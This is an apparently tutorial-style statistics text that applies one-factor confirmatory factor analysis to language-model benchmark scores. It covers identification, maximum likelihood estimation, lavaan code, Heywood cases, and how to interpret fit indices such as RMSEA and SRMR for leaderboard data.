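The factor's sign is also arbitrary. If every loading and every ability changed sign, the products λθ would stay the same, and the best language models would have the lowest abilities. Fixing one loading at 1 rules this out. If the analyst fixes the variance instead, the software may return all-negative loadings, and the analyst can reverse the signs of the loadings and abilities. Reversal cannot make a mixture of positive and negative loadings all positive. Such a mixture would mean that language models with more of the supposed ability do worse on some benchmarks.

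### Counting for six benchmarks and solving for three

With p benchmarks, the covariance matrix has p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries. Six benchmarks give 6 variances and 15 covariances, or 21 entries in total. Once the variance of ability is fixed at 1, the one-factor model has 6 loadings and 6 residual variances to estimate, which leaves 21 − 12 = 9 degrees of freedom. Standardizing the scores does not change this number, because it removes six variances and six parameters. Including the means does not change it either, because that adds six means and six intercepts.

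A factor model's degrees of freedom are the number of independent ways the data could contradict it. The model for the four tests in the example above has two, because three products have to be equal, which makes two separate equalities.

Three benchmarks leave none, but the analyst can solve for their loadings without a computer. Because each correlation is a product of two loadings,

r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃ = (λ₁λ₂)(λ₁λ₃) / (λ₂λ₃) = λ₁².

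In Ilić and Gignac's data, the mathematics composite correlates at 0.80 with GSM8K and at 0.78 with the US history test, and GSM8K and US history correlate at 0.67. The composite's squared loading is 0.80 × 0.78 / 0.67 = 0.93, so its loading is 0.965. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.83 for GSM8K and 0.81 for US history. Ilić and Gignac estimated a similar loading for the composite, 0.96, from all 12 tests with a more elaborate factor model.

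Multiplying the three loadings in pairs reproduces the correlations of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.67 exactly. Almost any three positive correlations can be reproduced this way, including those produced by Thomson's overlapping skills, so a perfect fit to three benchmarks is no evidence for a common factor.

Identification requires enough entries in the covariance matrix, but having enough does not guarantee it. Suppose four benchmarks are split evenly between two uncorrelated factors. The model has only 8 parameters to estimate from 10 variances and covariances. But the correlation within each pair determines only the product of its two loadings, so if the correlation is 0.48, loadings of 0.6 and 0.8 fit just as well as 0.5 and 0.96. UW SMART Center therefore recommends at least three observed variables per factor and warns that a factor with two needs to correlate with another factor. Even three may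 not be enough for some data. If benchmarks 2 and 3 are uncorrelated, the formula for λ₁² divides by zero, and if they are nearly uncorrelated, a tiny change in r₂₃ greatly changes the result.

### Equal loadings and the plain average

An analyst can also require all the benchmarks to have the same unstandardized loading. Psychometricians call such tests tau-equivalent. The model then implies that all the covariances are equal, which gives the data more ways to contradict it. With six benchmarks, this constraint reduces the number of parameters from 12 to 7 and raises the degrees of freedom from 9 to 14. With three benchmarks, it adds two degrees of freedom. Equal loadings would require the three covariances in the invented table to be equal, but they are 200, 150 and 120.

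If all the loadings are equal and all the residual variances are equal, a plain average of the benchmark scores ranks the language models exactly as the factor score does, and no other weighting estimates ability better. If only the loadings are equal, the average still measures ability, but giving more weight to benchmarks with smaller residual variances can improve the estimate. If the loadings are unequal, benchmarks that respond more strongly to ability should usually get more weight as well.

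Under the linear factor model, benchmark difficulty does not change how a plain average ranks language models, provided every model takes every benchmark. Difficulty affects the intercept, and a low intercept lowers every model's average equally. So difficulty, which is part of Federiakin's objection to the plain average, is not really the problem. How well a plain average works depends on the loadings and residual variances, and his estimates of both vary widely across benchmarks. In logits, the loadings range from 0.450 for MuSR to 1.706 for MATH, and the residual variances from 0.061 for BBH to 6.140 for MATH. The leaderboard averages percentages, however, so these estimates show only that a plain average of the logits would be a poor choice.

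### Maximum likelihood

With more than three benchmarks, no set of loadings will usually reproduce every covariance exactly, so the analyst needs a rule for choosing the best compromise. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the observed data would be most probable if the scores followed a multivariate normal distribution. This amounts to making the following discrepancy between the observed matrix S and the implied matrix Σ as small as possible:

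F = ln|Σ| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − ln|S| − p.

Here |Σ| is the determinant of Σ, which measures how much joint variation the factor model allows. Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is large when the model allows more variation than necessary, and the second is large when the data vary in ways that are nearly impossible under the model. The last two terms do not depend on the parameters, and they make F equal 0 when Σ equals S. The computer starts with a guess for the loadings and residual variances, calculates Σ and F, and adjusts the guess until F stops falling.

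F penalizes an error of a given size more when the correlations are high. Consider a single pair of standardized benchmarks with an error of 0.22. If the observed correlation is 0.36 and the implied one is 0.14, F is 0.06. If they are 0.95 and 0.73, F is 0.88, about 15 times as large. Maximum likelihood therefore gives the most weight to reproducing the highest correlations, which is why two nearly identical benchmarks can dominate the factor, as in the previous section's example.

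Benchmark scores are rarely normally distributed, even after a logit transformation. If the one-factor structure is correct, the estimated loadings still approach the true values as the sample grows. The standard errors and the test of fit are less dependable, because their ordinary formulas assume normality when calculating how much covariances vary from sample to sample. Robust maximum likelihood (MLR) corrects the standard errors and the test of fit without changing the estimates.

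MLR calculates sandwich standard errors. The ordinary formula uses only the curvature of the likelihood, or how sharply it falls as a parameter moves away from its best value. The sandwich formula also uses how much the cases vary in how strongly they pull on the parameter, so a few extreme language models widen the standard errors, as they should. For the test of fit, MLR divides the usual statistic by a correction factor that is about 1 for normal data. Federiakin reports a factor of 1.22 for the one-factor model of the corrected version 2 scores and 2.37 for version 1. Without the correction, the version 1 statistic would have been more than twice as large.

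Ilić and Gignac instead used ordinary maximum likelihood because their scores were continuous. Continuous scores can still be far from normally distributed, and on several of their tests the scores formed two clusters. But their confidence intervals for the loadings do not require a normal distribution, because they came from 5,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the language models.

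Hardy and colleagues analysed individual answers, which are only right or wrong, so they needed another method. They estimated the correlations between the continuous tendencies assumed to underlie the answers, then fitted the factor models to those correlations by weighted least squares. They also repeated the analysis with an algorithm that uses the answers directly.

### The analysis in code

Federiakin and Ilić and Gignac both used lavaan, a free package for the statistical language R. If the data table `scores` has one row per language model and one column per benchmark, the whole analysis takes a few lines:

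```r
library(lavaan)

one_factor <- 'ability =~ IFEval + BBH + MATH + GPQA + MuSR + MMLU_Pro'

fit <- cfa(one_factor, data = scores,
           std.lv = TRUE,          # fix the variance of ability at 1
           meanstructure = TRUE,   # estimate the intercepts too
           estimator = "MLR")      # robust maximum likelihood

summary(fit, standardized = TRUE, fit.measures = TRUE)
```

The symbol `=~` connects a factor to the scores that depend on it. The second line of code contains the entire hypothesis, which is that scores on all six benchmarks depend on one factor and have uncorrelated residuals. Any correlated residuals would have to be specified explicitly. Without `std.lv = TRUE`, the program fixes the first loading at 1. To get standard errors that allow for families of related language models, the analyst adds `cluster = "family"`, where the `family` column names each entry's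 family.

As lavaan's *A CFA example* shows, the output first shows whether the search ended normally, then lists the number of parameters, the number of observations and the degrees of freedom. These numbers are worth checking by hand. For the code above, the output should list 18 parameters (six loadings, six residual variances and six intercepts) and 9 degrees of freedom. Any other number means the program has fitted a different factor model from the one intended.

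### Estimates for the six benchmarks

For the chance-corrected scores, Federiakin's standardized estimates, before he made any changes to the structure, were:

| Benchmark | Loading | Squared loading | Residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 0.970 | 0.941 | 0.060 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.955 | 0.912 | 0.088 |
| GPQA | 0.652 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| IFEval | 0.591 | 0.349 | 0.651 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.567 | 0.321 | 0.678 |
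| MuSR | 0.547 | 0.299 | 0.700 |

The squared loading and the residual variance add up to 1 in every row, apart from rounding. For IFEval, 0.591² = 0.349, and 1 − 0.349 = 0.651. Checking this sum is a quick way to detect a misprint or a table that mixes standardized and unstandardized numbers.

The model's implied correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. It is 0.970 × 0.955 = 0.93 for BBH and MMLU-Pro, and 0.591 × 0.547 = 0.32 for IFEval and MuSR. The lowest of the 15 implied correlations is 0.31, between MATH and MuSR. The size of the loadings does not show how well the model fits, which depends on how closely the observed correlations match the implied ones.

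The six squared loadings average 0.54, so the factor accounts for about 54% of the variance in the standardized scores. It accounts for an average of 93% of the variance in BBH and MMLU-Pro, but only 35% in the other four benchmarks. The factor is close to what BBH and MMLU-Pro have in common, and the other benchmarks have little influence on it. The overall percentage also depends on the scale of the scores. In unstandardized logits, where MATH and GPQA vary most, the same estimates give 43%.

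Other studies have found larger shares. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, the single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks, all of which had loadings above 0.76. Ilić and Gignac's general factor accounted for 65.6%. The share also depends on the choice of benchmarks and language models, so we can't conclude from the smaller share on the newer leaderboard that general ability matters less there.

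### Noise and skill in the residual

The residual variance mixes noise with real skill that only one benchmark requires, so "error" is an inaccurate name for it. With a single score per benchmark, the factor model cannot separate the two, because neither correlates with anything else in the table.

For some benchmarks, we can roughly estimate how much of the residual variance comes from the choice of questions. If a language model follows 40% of the instructions in IFEval, which is about average, its score on the logit scale has a sampling variance of 1/(541 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.008. This is the variance we would expect from replacing the 541 prompts with similar ones, and it is only about 1% of IFEval's residual variance of 0.832 on the same scale. For MuSR, which has fewer questions per task and scores close to chance, a similar calculation gives a sampling variance of about 0.16, or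 a third of the residual variance of 0.47.

Federiakin attributes the large residuals of IFEval, MATH and MuSR to more specialized abilities. This seems right for IFEval but is less convincing for MuSR, where much of the residual may be luck, and for MATH, where some of it probably comes from the old scoring program's errors with answer formats.

Analysts who have the answers to individual questions can separate benchmark-specific skill from luck with the questions more directly, by splitting each benchmark's questions at random into two halves. A specific skill raises a language model's score on both halves, while luck affects each half separately. Hardy and colleagues used individual answers in a similar way, estimating one general factor and, for each benchmark, a further factor for what its answers still had in common.

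Their results confirm that IFEval measures something distinct. Language models with a chat template (a fixed format for conversations, which usually indicates training to follow instructions) scored 1.82 points higher on the IFEval factor, by far the largest such effect for any benchmark. Model size had almost no effect on this factor. No kind of training made more than a 0.17-point difference on the BBH factor, which is consistent with the small residual variance of BBH in Federiakin's analysis.

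A low loading is therefore no reason to discard a benchmark. A developer who wants to know whether a language model follows instructions may learn the most from the part of its IFEval score that general ability does not explain.

### Negative residual variances

Sometimes the program returns a negative residual variance, an impossible result known as a Heywood case. In a one-factor model, the standardized loading is then greater than 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The search may still have ended normally, because lavaan allows negative variances by default and only prints a warning.

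A wrong model structure is a common cause of negative residual variances. In Ilić and Gignac's data, WinoGrande correlates at 0.95 with HellaSwag and at 0.73 with the mathematics composite, and HellaSwag correlates at 0.61 with the composite. A one-factor model of these three, without GSM8K, gives WinoGrande a squared loading of 0.95 × 0.73 / 0.61 = 1.14 and therefore a residual variance of −0.14. The composite's loading, which was 0.965 when estimated with GSM8K and US history, falls to 0.68. The model attributes the entire correlation between WinoGrande and HellaSwag to general ability, but general ability alone cannot make that correlation so high while leaving their correlations with mathematics so much lower.

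Chance can also produce a negative estimate. If a benchmark's true residual variance is close to zero, sampling error will push the estimate below zero in some samples, more often when there are few language models or few benchmarks. In Federiakin's version 2 analysis, BBH has an unstandardized residual variance of 0.061 with a standard error of 0.015, and MMLU-Pro has 0.128 with a standard error of 0.046, so both 95% confidence intervals are above zero. But he treated related language models as independent, which may have made the standard errors too small. If they were 2.4 times too small, as in the example of 200 families in the previous section, both intervals would include zero.

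When a benchmark's estimated residual variance is negative, the analyst should first check the data for near-duplicate benchmarks and for a few extreme language models that produce a high correlation by themselves. If the confidence interval for the variance lies entirely below zero, chance is an unlikely explanation and the factor structure needs to change, perhaps by merging two benchmarks or letting their residuals correlate. If the estimate is only slightly negative and the interval includes zero, the analyst can fix the variance at zero and report having done so. Fixing it at zero makes the factor identical to that benchmark, apart from its scale, so it is hard to keep calling the factor general ability. Forbidding negative values in the software is the worst option, because it removes the warning without fixing the cause.

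Federiakin ran into the problem in version 1, which included ARC, a set of grade-school science questions. In his first one-factor model of 3,792 language models, ARC had a loading of 0.997 and a standardized residual variance of 0.005. Its unstandardized residual variance was 1.017 with a standard error of 0.735, so it was not clearly different from zero. He then allowed pairs of residuals to correlate, one pair at a time. Adding the third pair, ARC and WinoGrande, made ARC's residual variance negative, so he went back to the model with two correlated pairs. He took the negative estimate as a sign of poor convergence, but ARC had almost no residual variance in the first model, so there was almost nothing that could correlate with WinoGrande's residual.

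In Ilić and Gignac's first factor model, the negative variances belonged to abilities instead of tests. The model assigned three tests to each of four abilities (fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge) and placed a general ability above the four. Each of the four had a residual variance, the part of its variance that general ability did not explain. Two of these residual variances were significantly negative, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Ilić and Gignac did not say which two.

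Their published correlations suggest that fluid reasoning was one of them. Its three tests were HellaSwag, GSM8K and a set of elementary mathematics questions, which correlate with each other at only 0.55 on average. They correlate at 0.74 with the three tests of domain knowledge, which correlate with each other at 0.98. If each group of tests measured one ability, the correlation between the two abilities would be about 0.74 divided by the square root of 0.55 × 0.98, or 1.01, which is impossible. Estimated in a similar way, quantitative knowledge correlates at 0.96 with fluid reasoning and 0.86 with domain knowledge. Putting these three correlations into the formula for three benchmarks gives fluid reasoning a squared loading of 1.01 × 0.96 / 0.86 = 1.13 on general ability, and so a residual variance of −0.13. The likely mistake was grouping HellaSwag with two mathematics tests because all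 three seemed to require reasoning, when its scores were much more closely related to WinoGrande and the knowledge tests.

In the exploratory analysis that followed, which had two correlated factors, HellaSwag had a loading of 1.07, which Ilić and Gignac took as a sign of instability. A loading above 1 is weaker evidence of a problem here than in a one-factor model. The two factors correlated at 0.78, and when factors correlate, a loading is a regression weight rather than a correlation, so it can exceed 1 while the residual variance stays positive.

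## Judging whether one factor fits

The software estimates loadings whether or not one factor can explain the correlations. To check whether it can, the analyst compares the observed covariance matrix S with the matrix Σ that the one-factor model implies. The usual measures of fit weight the differences between the two matrices differently, and on the older leaderboard they lead to contradictory conclusions.

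### The chi-square test

The chi-square statistic is the smallest discrepancy F that the estimation could reach, multiplied by the number of language models:

χ² = N × F.

If a single factor is exactly right and the scores are normally distributed, the average of this statistic is about equal to its degrees of freedom. With six benchmarks there are 9 degrees of freedom, and only 5% of samples give a value above 16.9. Federiakin's robust statistic for version 1 is 1,332.4, far above 16.9, so the test rejects the one-factor model.

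*The Relationship between the Standardized Root Mean Square Residual and Model Misspecification* points out that the chi-square test tests for exact fit, while most factor models are at least slightly wrong. A small error is much easier to detect in a large sample. If F is 0.01 in the population, the chi-square statistic should average about 11 with 200 language models, and the test will usually miss the error. With 3,792 language models, the statistic should average about 47, and the test will almost always detect the error. According to *The Ethical Use of Fit Indices in Structural Equation Modeling*, the test rejects most models once the sample exceeds 400.

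Federiakin reports the test but does not use it for decisions because of its "generally high Type I error rates", meaning that it too often rejects correct hypotheses. This is a risk when scores aren't normal, but his robust statistic corrects for that. A better reason to distrust the test is that some language models are related, and treating them as independent inflates the statistic. But neither problem could plausibly raise the statistic from near 9 to above 1,300.

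### Four fit indices

Exact fit is a strict standard in large samples, so analysts also report fit indices, which measure the size of the misfit. Federiakin uses the four most common ones.

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) is the misfit per degree of freedom:

RMSEA = √[max(χ² − df, 0) / (df × N)].

Subtracting the degrees of freedom removes the part of χ² that chance would produce even if the factor model were correct. Konold (2023) divides by N, as here, while the Personality Project divides by N − 1. The choice makes no practical difference with thousands of language models.

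The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the one-factor model with a baseline model in which the benchmarks are completely uncorrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²_B − df_B).

The subscript B marks the baseline, and negative differences count as zero. The baseline for six benchmarks has 15 degrees of freedom, one for each correlation it sets to zero. A CFI of 0.90 means the factor removes 90% of the baseline's misfit.

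The Tucker-Lewis index (TLI) makes the same comparison per degree of freedom:

TLI = 1 − [(χ² − df) / df] / [(χ²_B − df_B) / df_B].

With six benchmarks, the Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is 15/9, or about 1.67, times as far from 1 as the comparative fit index (CFI), so it is always the stricter of the two.

The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is the typical difference between an observed correlation and the one the factor model implies. The analyst squares the differences, averages them over the entries of the correlation matrix and takes the square root, without using χ².

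| Index | Perfect fit | Hu and Bentler's cutoff | Federiakin: acceptable | Federiakin: good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | 0 | at most about 0.06 | below 0.08 | below 0.05 |
| SRMR | 0 | at most about 0.08 | below 0.08 | below 0.05 |
| CFI and TLI | 1 | at least about 0.95 | above 0.90 | above 0.95 |

The cutoffs in the third column come from simulations that Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler published in 1999. Michael Browne and Robert Cudeck had earlier suggested 0.05 and 0.08 for RMSEA, based on practical experience. None of these numbers follows from the mathematics of factor analysis.

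### The calculation for version 1

RMSEA and CFI are meant to measure the size of the misfit, so the analyst first multiplies each robust χ² by its scaling factor (also called the correction factor) to recover the ordinary χ². The part of the ordinary χ² due to chance is the scaling factor times the degrees of freedom.

| Version 1, 3,792 language models | One factor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Robust chi-square | 1,332.4 | 10,613.7 |
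| Scaling factor | 2.372 | 3.010 |
| Degrees of freedom | 9 | 15 |
| Chi-square × factor | 3,160.5 | 31,947.2 |
| Factor × degrees of freedom | 21.3 | 45.2 |
| Remaining misfit | 3,139.2 | 31,902.1 |

The last row gives all three indices:

RMSEA = √[3,139.2 / (9 × 3,792)] = 0.30

CFI = 1 − 3,139.2 / 31,902.1 = 0.90

TLI = 1 − (3,139.2 / 9) / (31,902.1 / 15) = 0.84

Federiakin reports an RMSEA of 0.304, a CFI of 0.901 and a TLI of 0.836. Putting the robust chi-square directly into the RMSEA formula would have given 0.20, so researchers need to state which version of the RMSEA they report.

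The SRMR can't be calculated from these totals, but Federiakin reports it as 0.054. By his cutoffs, SRMR is acceptable, CFI is barely acceptable, TLI is poor, and RMSEA is almost four times the limit. Sampling error can't explain the high RMSEA, because its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.294 to 0.314.

The SRMR slightly understates the error in the correlations because its average also includes the six variances and, in lavaan, the six means if the analyst estimates intercepts. The one-factor model reproduces all twelve exactly, so only 15 of the 27 residuals can differ from zero. The typical error in the 15 correlations is therefore about 0.054 × √(27/15), or 0.07. This is still small compared with the correlations, which are mostly above 0.6, and it does not by itself explain an RMSEA of 0.30.

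### The same errors with different residual variances

Two invented sets each contain six benchmarks, grouped into three pairs. The two benchmarks in a pair have a little in common beyond general ability. In both sets, the one-factor model underestimates the correlation within each pair by 0.04 and overestimates all the other correlations by 0.01.

| | Strong loadings | Weak loadings |
|---|---|---|
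| Observed correlation within pairs | 0.94 | 0.34 |
| Observed correlation between pairs | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Correlation implied by one factor | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Loading of each benchmark | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Residual variance of each benchmark | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SRMR | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| F | 0.592 | 0.012 |
| RMSEA, or √(F/9) | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| CFI | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The errors are identical, but F is about 50 times as large when the loadings are strong. Maximum likelihood penalizes errors in high correlations more because the data determine those correlations more precisely. The standard error of a correlation r is roughly (1 − r²)/√N. With 3,792 language models, it is 0.003 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.015 for a correlation of 0.3. An error of 0.04 is therefore 13 standard errors at a correlation of 0.9 and fewer than three at 0.3.

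Better measurement can make a factor model look worse, a problem methodologists call the reliability paradox. *When fit indices and residuals are incompatible* (2002) reported an example in real data, where the errors in the correlations were very small but the fit indices were bad. An artificial data set with the same errors but larger residual variances had excellent fit indices. *The SEM Reliability Paradox in a Bayesian Framework* (2024) investigated whether Bayesian measures of fit have the same problem.

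The older leaderboard meets the conditions for this paradox. Four of its six benchmarks have loadings above 0.9, and the residual variance is only 0.005 for ARC (school science questions) and 0.083 for WinoGrande (filling gaps in sentences). To convert an error in a correlation into a residual correlation, we divide it by the square root of the product of the two benchmarks' residual variances. For ARC and WinoGrande, that square root is 0.02, so an error of 0.01 amounts to a residual correlation of about 0.5. For GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, the same error amounts to a residual correlation of 0.02.

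The high RMSEA reflects a real misfit. In the invented set with strong loadings, general ability accounts for 89% of each benchmark's variance, the skill shared within a pair for 5%, and noise or benchmark-specific skill for 6%. The shared skill is therefore 45% of the variance that general ability leaves unexplained, compared with only 7% in the set with weak loadings. RMSEA is sensitive to this difference and SRMR is not. The model's errors hardly matter in either set for predicting one benchmark score from another, but the claim that the benchmarks share nothing except general ability is badly wrong in the set with strong loadings.

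Moshagen and Auerswald (2018) came to a similar conclusion in *On Congruence and Incongruence of Measures of Fit in Structural Equation Modeling*. They found that high loadings do not worsen RMSEA if misfit is measured by F, and that they appear to do so only when the average error in the correlations is held constant. Higher loadings then raise RMSEA if the links between tests and factors are misspecified, but lower it if the relations between factors are. Moshagen and Auerswald therefore treat disagreement between indices as a clue to the source of the misfit. A one-factor model has no relations between factors to get wrong, so the pattern on version 1 (high RMSEA, low SRMR) fits the first kind of misspecification, in which some of the benchmarks share something besides the factor.

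### Cutoffs for one-factor models

*The simulation-cum-ROC approach* notes that Hu and Bentler's simulations used three factors and 15 test items, which is very different from a single factor behind six benchmarks. *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit* lists several things that change fit indices even when the factor model is equally wrong, including sample size, loading size and the number of items per factor. An RMSEA of 0.20 can go with acceptable fit when loadings are near 0.9, and even 0.06 can mean poor fit when they are near 0.4.

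RMSEA divides misfit by the degrees of freedom, so the same misfit gives a higher RMSEA when there are only nine. It is also less stable in small samples. With 200 language models and a perfectly correct one-factor model, 5% of samples would still give an RMSEA above 0.066. *Evaluating SEM Model Fit with Small Degrees of Freedom* recommends relying more on SRMR and CFI when there are few degrees of freedom. This advice is most useful when keeping one entry per family leaves few language models. With 3,792 language models, only 5% of samples would give an RMSEA above 0.015, so chance would not explain a high value.

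One remedy is to simulate cutoffs for the specific factor model being tested. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* describes one such method, dynamic fit index cutoffs, which generalizes Hu and Bentler's method. Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf adapted it to one-factor models in 2023. Their version uses the estimated loadings to simulate many data sets, some with a single factor and some with residual correlations of 0.3 added between pairs of items. It then fits a one-factor model to each data set and searches for index values that separate the two groups. The added correlations involve a third of the items in the mildest case and all of them in the most severe.

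The results can differ greatly from the usual cutoffs. *The simulation-cum-ROC approach* reports limits of 0.097 for RMSEA, 0.972 for CFI and 0.031 for SRMR for five questions about self-esteem. The observed RMSEA of 0.074 is above Hu and Bentler's cutoff but below this one. *Psychometric properties and measurement invariance of the short form of grit scale* reports limits of 0.047, 0.966 and 0.033 for eight questions about perseverance answered by Korean elementary-school children. In both examples the SRMR limit is less than half the customary 0.08. High loadings should lower it further, because a given correlation between residuals then has a smaller effect on the observed correlation.

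For version 1, we can predict the RMSEA result without running the simulation. A residual correlation of 0.3 between two benchmarks raises F by at most −ln(1 − 0.3²), or 0.094, whatever the loadings are. Six benchmarks form three separate pairs, so in the most severe case F is at most 0.28 and RMSEA is at most √(0.28/9), or 0.18. The observed RMSEA of 0.30 is far above that. Loadings and degrees of freedom may account for an RMSEA above 0.06 but not for one this high, so the one-factor model of version 1 fits badly by a standard designed for such models.

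### Better fit on version 2

A single factor fits the newer leaderboard's six benchmarks better. The table also includes Hardy and colleagues' results from answers to individual questions on the same leaderboard. These results are medians over many random sets of questions.

| One-factor model | RMSEA | CFI | TLI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, benchmark scores | 0.304 | 0.901 | 0.836 | 0.054 |
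| Version 2, raw benchmark scores | 0.134 | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.038 |
| Version 2, chance-corrected benchmark scores | 0.092 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.028 |
| Version 2, single questions | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.14 |

For Federiakin's version 2 analyses, the method used above reproduces the CFI and TLI almost exactly but gives a different RMSEA from the one reported: 0.125 for the raw scores and 0.088 for the corrected ones. The discrepancy is unexplained, but the reported and recalculated values are all above his limit of 0.08. RMSEA for the raw scores also exceeds 0.10, the most that a single pair of benchmarks with a residual correlation of 0.3 could produce. Because RMSEA for the corrected scores is below 0.10, determining whether they pass the mildest version of McNeish and Wolf's test would require a simulation.

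The corrected scores fit better on every index, but this does not show that they measure general ability better. With the correction and the logit, GPQA's residual variance doubled from 0.287 to 0.575, probably because the transformation magnified differences due to lucky guesses. Noise in a benchmark lowers its correlations with all the others, which also shrinks the factor model's errors in those correlations, so adding random numbers to the scores would improve the fit too.

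Dependence among related language models could also explain some of the misfit on version 2. Suppose it multiplies the sampling variance of the covariances by 5.75, as in the invented example of 200 families in the section on preparing the scores. The part of the chi-square due to chance is then also 5.75 times as large. Dividing the robust statistic for the corrected scores by 5.75 lowers it from 96.9 to 16.8, just below the 16.9 needed for rejection, and the recalculated RMSEA falls from 0.088 to 0.063. On version 1, the same adjustment hardly changes RMSEA. Version 2's corrected scores may therefore be nearly compatible with a single factor, but no published analysis has used the standard errors and tests needed to determine this.

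### Benchmark scores and single questions

For a one-factor model fitted to individual questions, RMSEA just meets Hu and Bentler's cutoff, but CFI, TLI and SRMR miss theirs by a wide margin. For one fitted to benchmark scores from the same leaderboard, only RMSEA misses its cutoff.

CFI is low for single questions partly because the baseline model, which assumes no correlations, already fits them fairly well. For any factor model that fits less than perfectly, 1 − TLI equals the square of the ratio between its RMSEA and the baseline's RMSEA. On version 1, the benchmarks are highly correlated, so the baseline has an RMSEA of 0.75, and an RMSEA of 0.30 is a great improvement. For single questions, the published medians imply a baseline RMSEA of only about 0.11, because one question reveals little about a language model and most questions therefore correlate weakly. Even an RMSEA of 0.06 is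 then only a modest improvement.

RMSEA is low for the opposite reason to the one on version 1. Single questions have large residual variances and their correlations are imprecise, so an error of 0.14 raises RMSEA relatively little. The misfit is also spread over hundreds of degrees of freedom. This RMSEA comes from weighted least squares, so it is not on quite the same scale as one from maximum likelihood.

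Averaging can also remove evidence against a single factor. If each benchmark requires a skill of its own, questions from the same benchmark might correlate at 0.25 and questions from different benchmarks at 0.15. Fitting one factor to five such questions from each of six benchmarks gives an RMSEA of 0.04 and a CFI of 0.85, similar to what Hardy and colleagues found. But if we average 100 such questions for each benchmark, all 15 correlations between the averages are 0.58, so one factor with equal loadings reproduces them perfectly. The benchmark-specific skills still affect the scores, but with only one average per benchmark, their effect becomes part of the residual variance.

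The two analyses therefore test different hypotheses. The analysis of benchmark scores tests whether one factor explains the correlations between benchmarks, while the analysis of single questions tests whether that factor also explains the correlations between questions from the same benchmark. Hardy and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the second hypothesis, but the first could still be nearly true. They warn that RMSEA can be sensitive to trivial errors in samples as large as theirs, but an SRMR of 0.14 indicates more than trivial errors.

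Hardy and colleagues also tested how well each structure predicted held-out answers, using the AUC, which is the probability that a correct answer receives a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. The single factor had a median AUC of 0.87. A structure with a separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark reached 0.90, although its CFI was only 0.31. A factor model can therefore predict individual answers well even when it badly misrepresents the relations between benchmarks.

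### Good fit, strong loadings and causes

A one-factor model can fit well even when its loadings are weak. If six benchmarks were unrelated, a model with loadings of zero would reproduce their correlations perfectly, and both RMSEA and SRMR would be 0. Loadings can also be high when the fit is poor. On version 1, they range from 0.65 to nearly 1, but RMSEA is 0.30. Federiakin acknowledges the poor fit but still concludes that version 1 supports a single general factor, largely because the loadings are high. High loadings show that the scores have a lot in common, but they don't rule out more than one common factor.

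Even a perfect fit would leave the cause of the correlations open. Suppose that all six benchmarks correlate at exactly 0.5. At least three explanations produce this result:

- A single ability affects every benchmark, and each has a loading of 0.71.
- Thomson's overlapping skills produce the correlations, with any two benchmarks sharing half of the skills that each requires.
- There is no common cause, but the skills needed for different benchmarks directly support one another. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 1/6 after controlling for the other four.

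All three explanations imply the same covariance matrix, so they would produce the same chi-square and the same value on every fit index. Statisticians call such factor models equivalent, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Federiakin mentions research on the third kind of explanation, which treats a factor as a compact description of the data rather than a cause. Hardy and colleagues likewise write that choosing a latent structure "is not ontology".

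An experiment could better test whether a common ability produces the correlations or the skills directly support one another. A developer might train a language model narrowly on the format of one benchmark and then retest it on the others. A gain confined to that benchmark's residual would leave the other scores unchanged under the first explanation but should raise them under the second.

### What to report

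With lavaan, two commands produce most of what a reader needs to check the fit:

```r
fitMeasures(fit, c("chisq.scaled", "df.scaled", "chisq.scaling.factor",
  "baseline.chisq.scaled", "baseline.df.scaled",
  "baseline.chisq.scaling.factor",
  "rmsea.robust", "rmsea.ci.lower.robust", "rmsea.ci.upper.robust",
  "cfi.robust", "tli.robust", "srmr"))

residuals(fit, type = "cor")
```

The first command prints the chi-square values, their scaling factors and the four indices. Federiakin published all of these numbers, so readers can recalculate his results. A report should also give the number of language models and model families, any transformation of the scores, the estimation method, and the standardized loadings and residual variances. Analysts should choose their cutoffs before seeing the results and, where possible, derive them from simulations based on their own factor model.

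The second command prints the difference between the observed and implied correlation for each pair of benchmarks. Six benchmarks have only 15 pairs, so it makes sense to report them all. An SRMR of 0.05 could come from small errors everywhere or from one pair that the factor model fits badly, and the analyst would respond differently to each. It also helps to print each difference as a residual correlation, because small errors matter more between benchmarks with small residual variances.

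## When one factor fits badly: residual correlations and additional factors

If one factor fits badly, the analyst can let some pairs of residuals correlate or add more factors. Either change improves the fit to the data at hand, even when it captures only chance patterns, so the analyst needs to know which changes would also hold for other language models.

### Modification indices

A modification index estimates how much the chi-square statistic would fall if the analyst freed one of the model's fixed parameters. In a one-factor model of six benchmarks, the usual candidates are the 15 residual correlations, which are all fixed at 0.

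The software calculates all 15 indices from a single fit. Let c be the residual covariance between two benchmarks. Near c = 0, the log-likelihood approximately follows the curve

log L(c) ≈ log L(0) + Uc − Ic²/2,

where U is the slope at 0 and I is the curvature, allowing for adjustments in the other parameters. The curve peaks at c = U/I. This value is the expected parameter change, a forecast of what the residual covariance would be if the analyst freed it. At the peak, the log-likelihood is U²/(2I) higher than at 0. Chi-square falls by twice that amount, so the modification index is U²/I.

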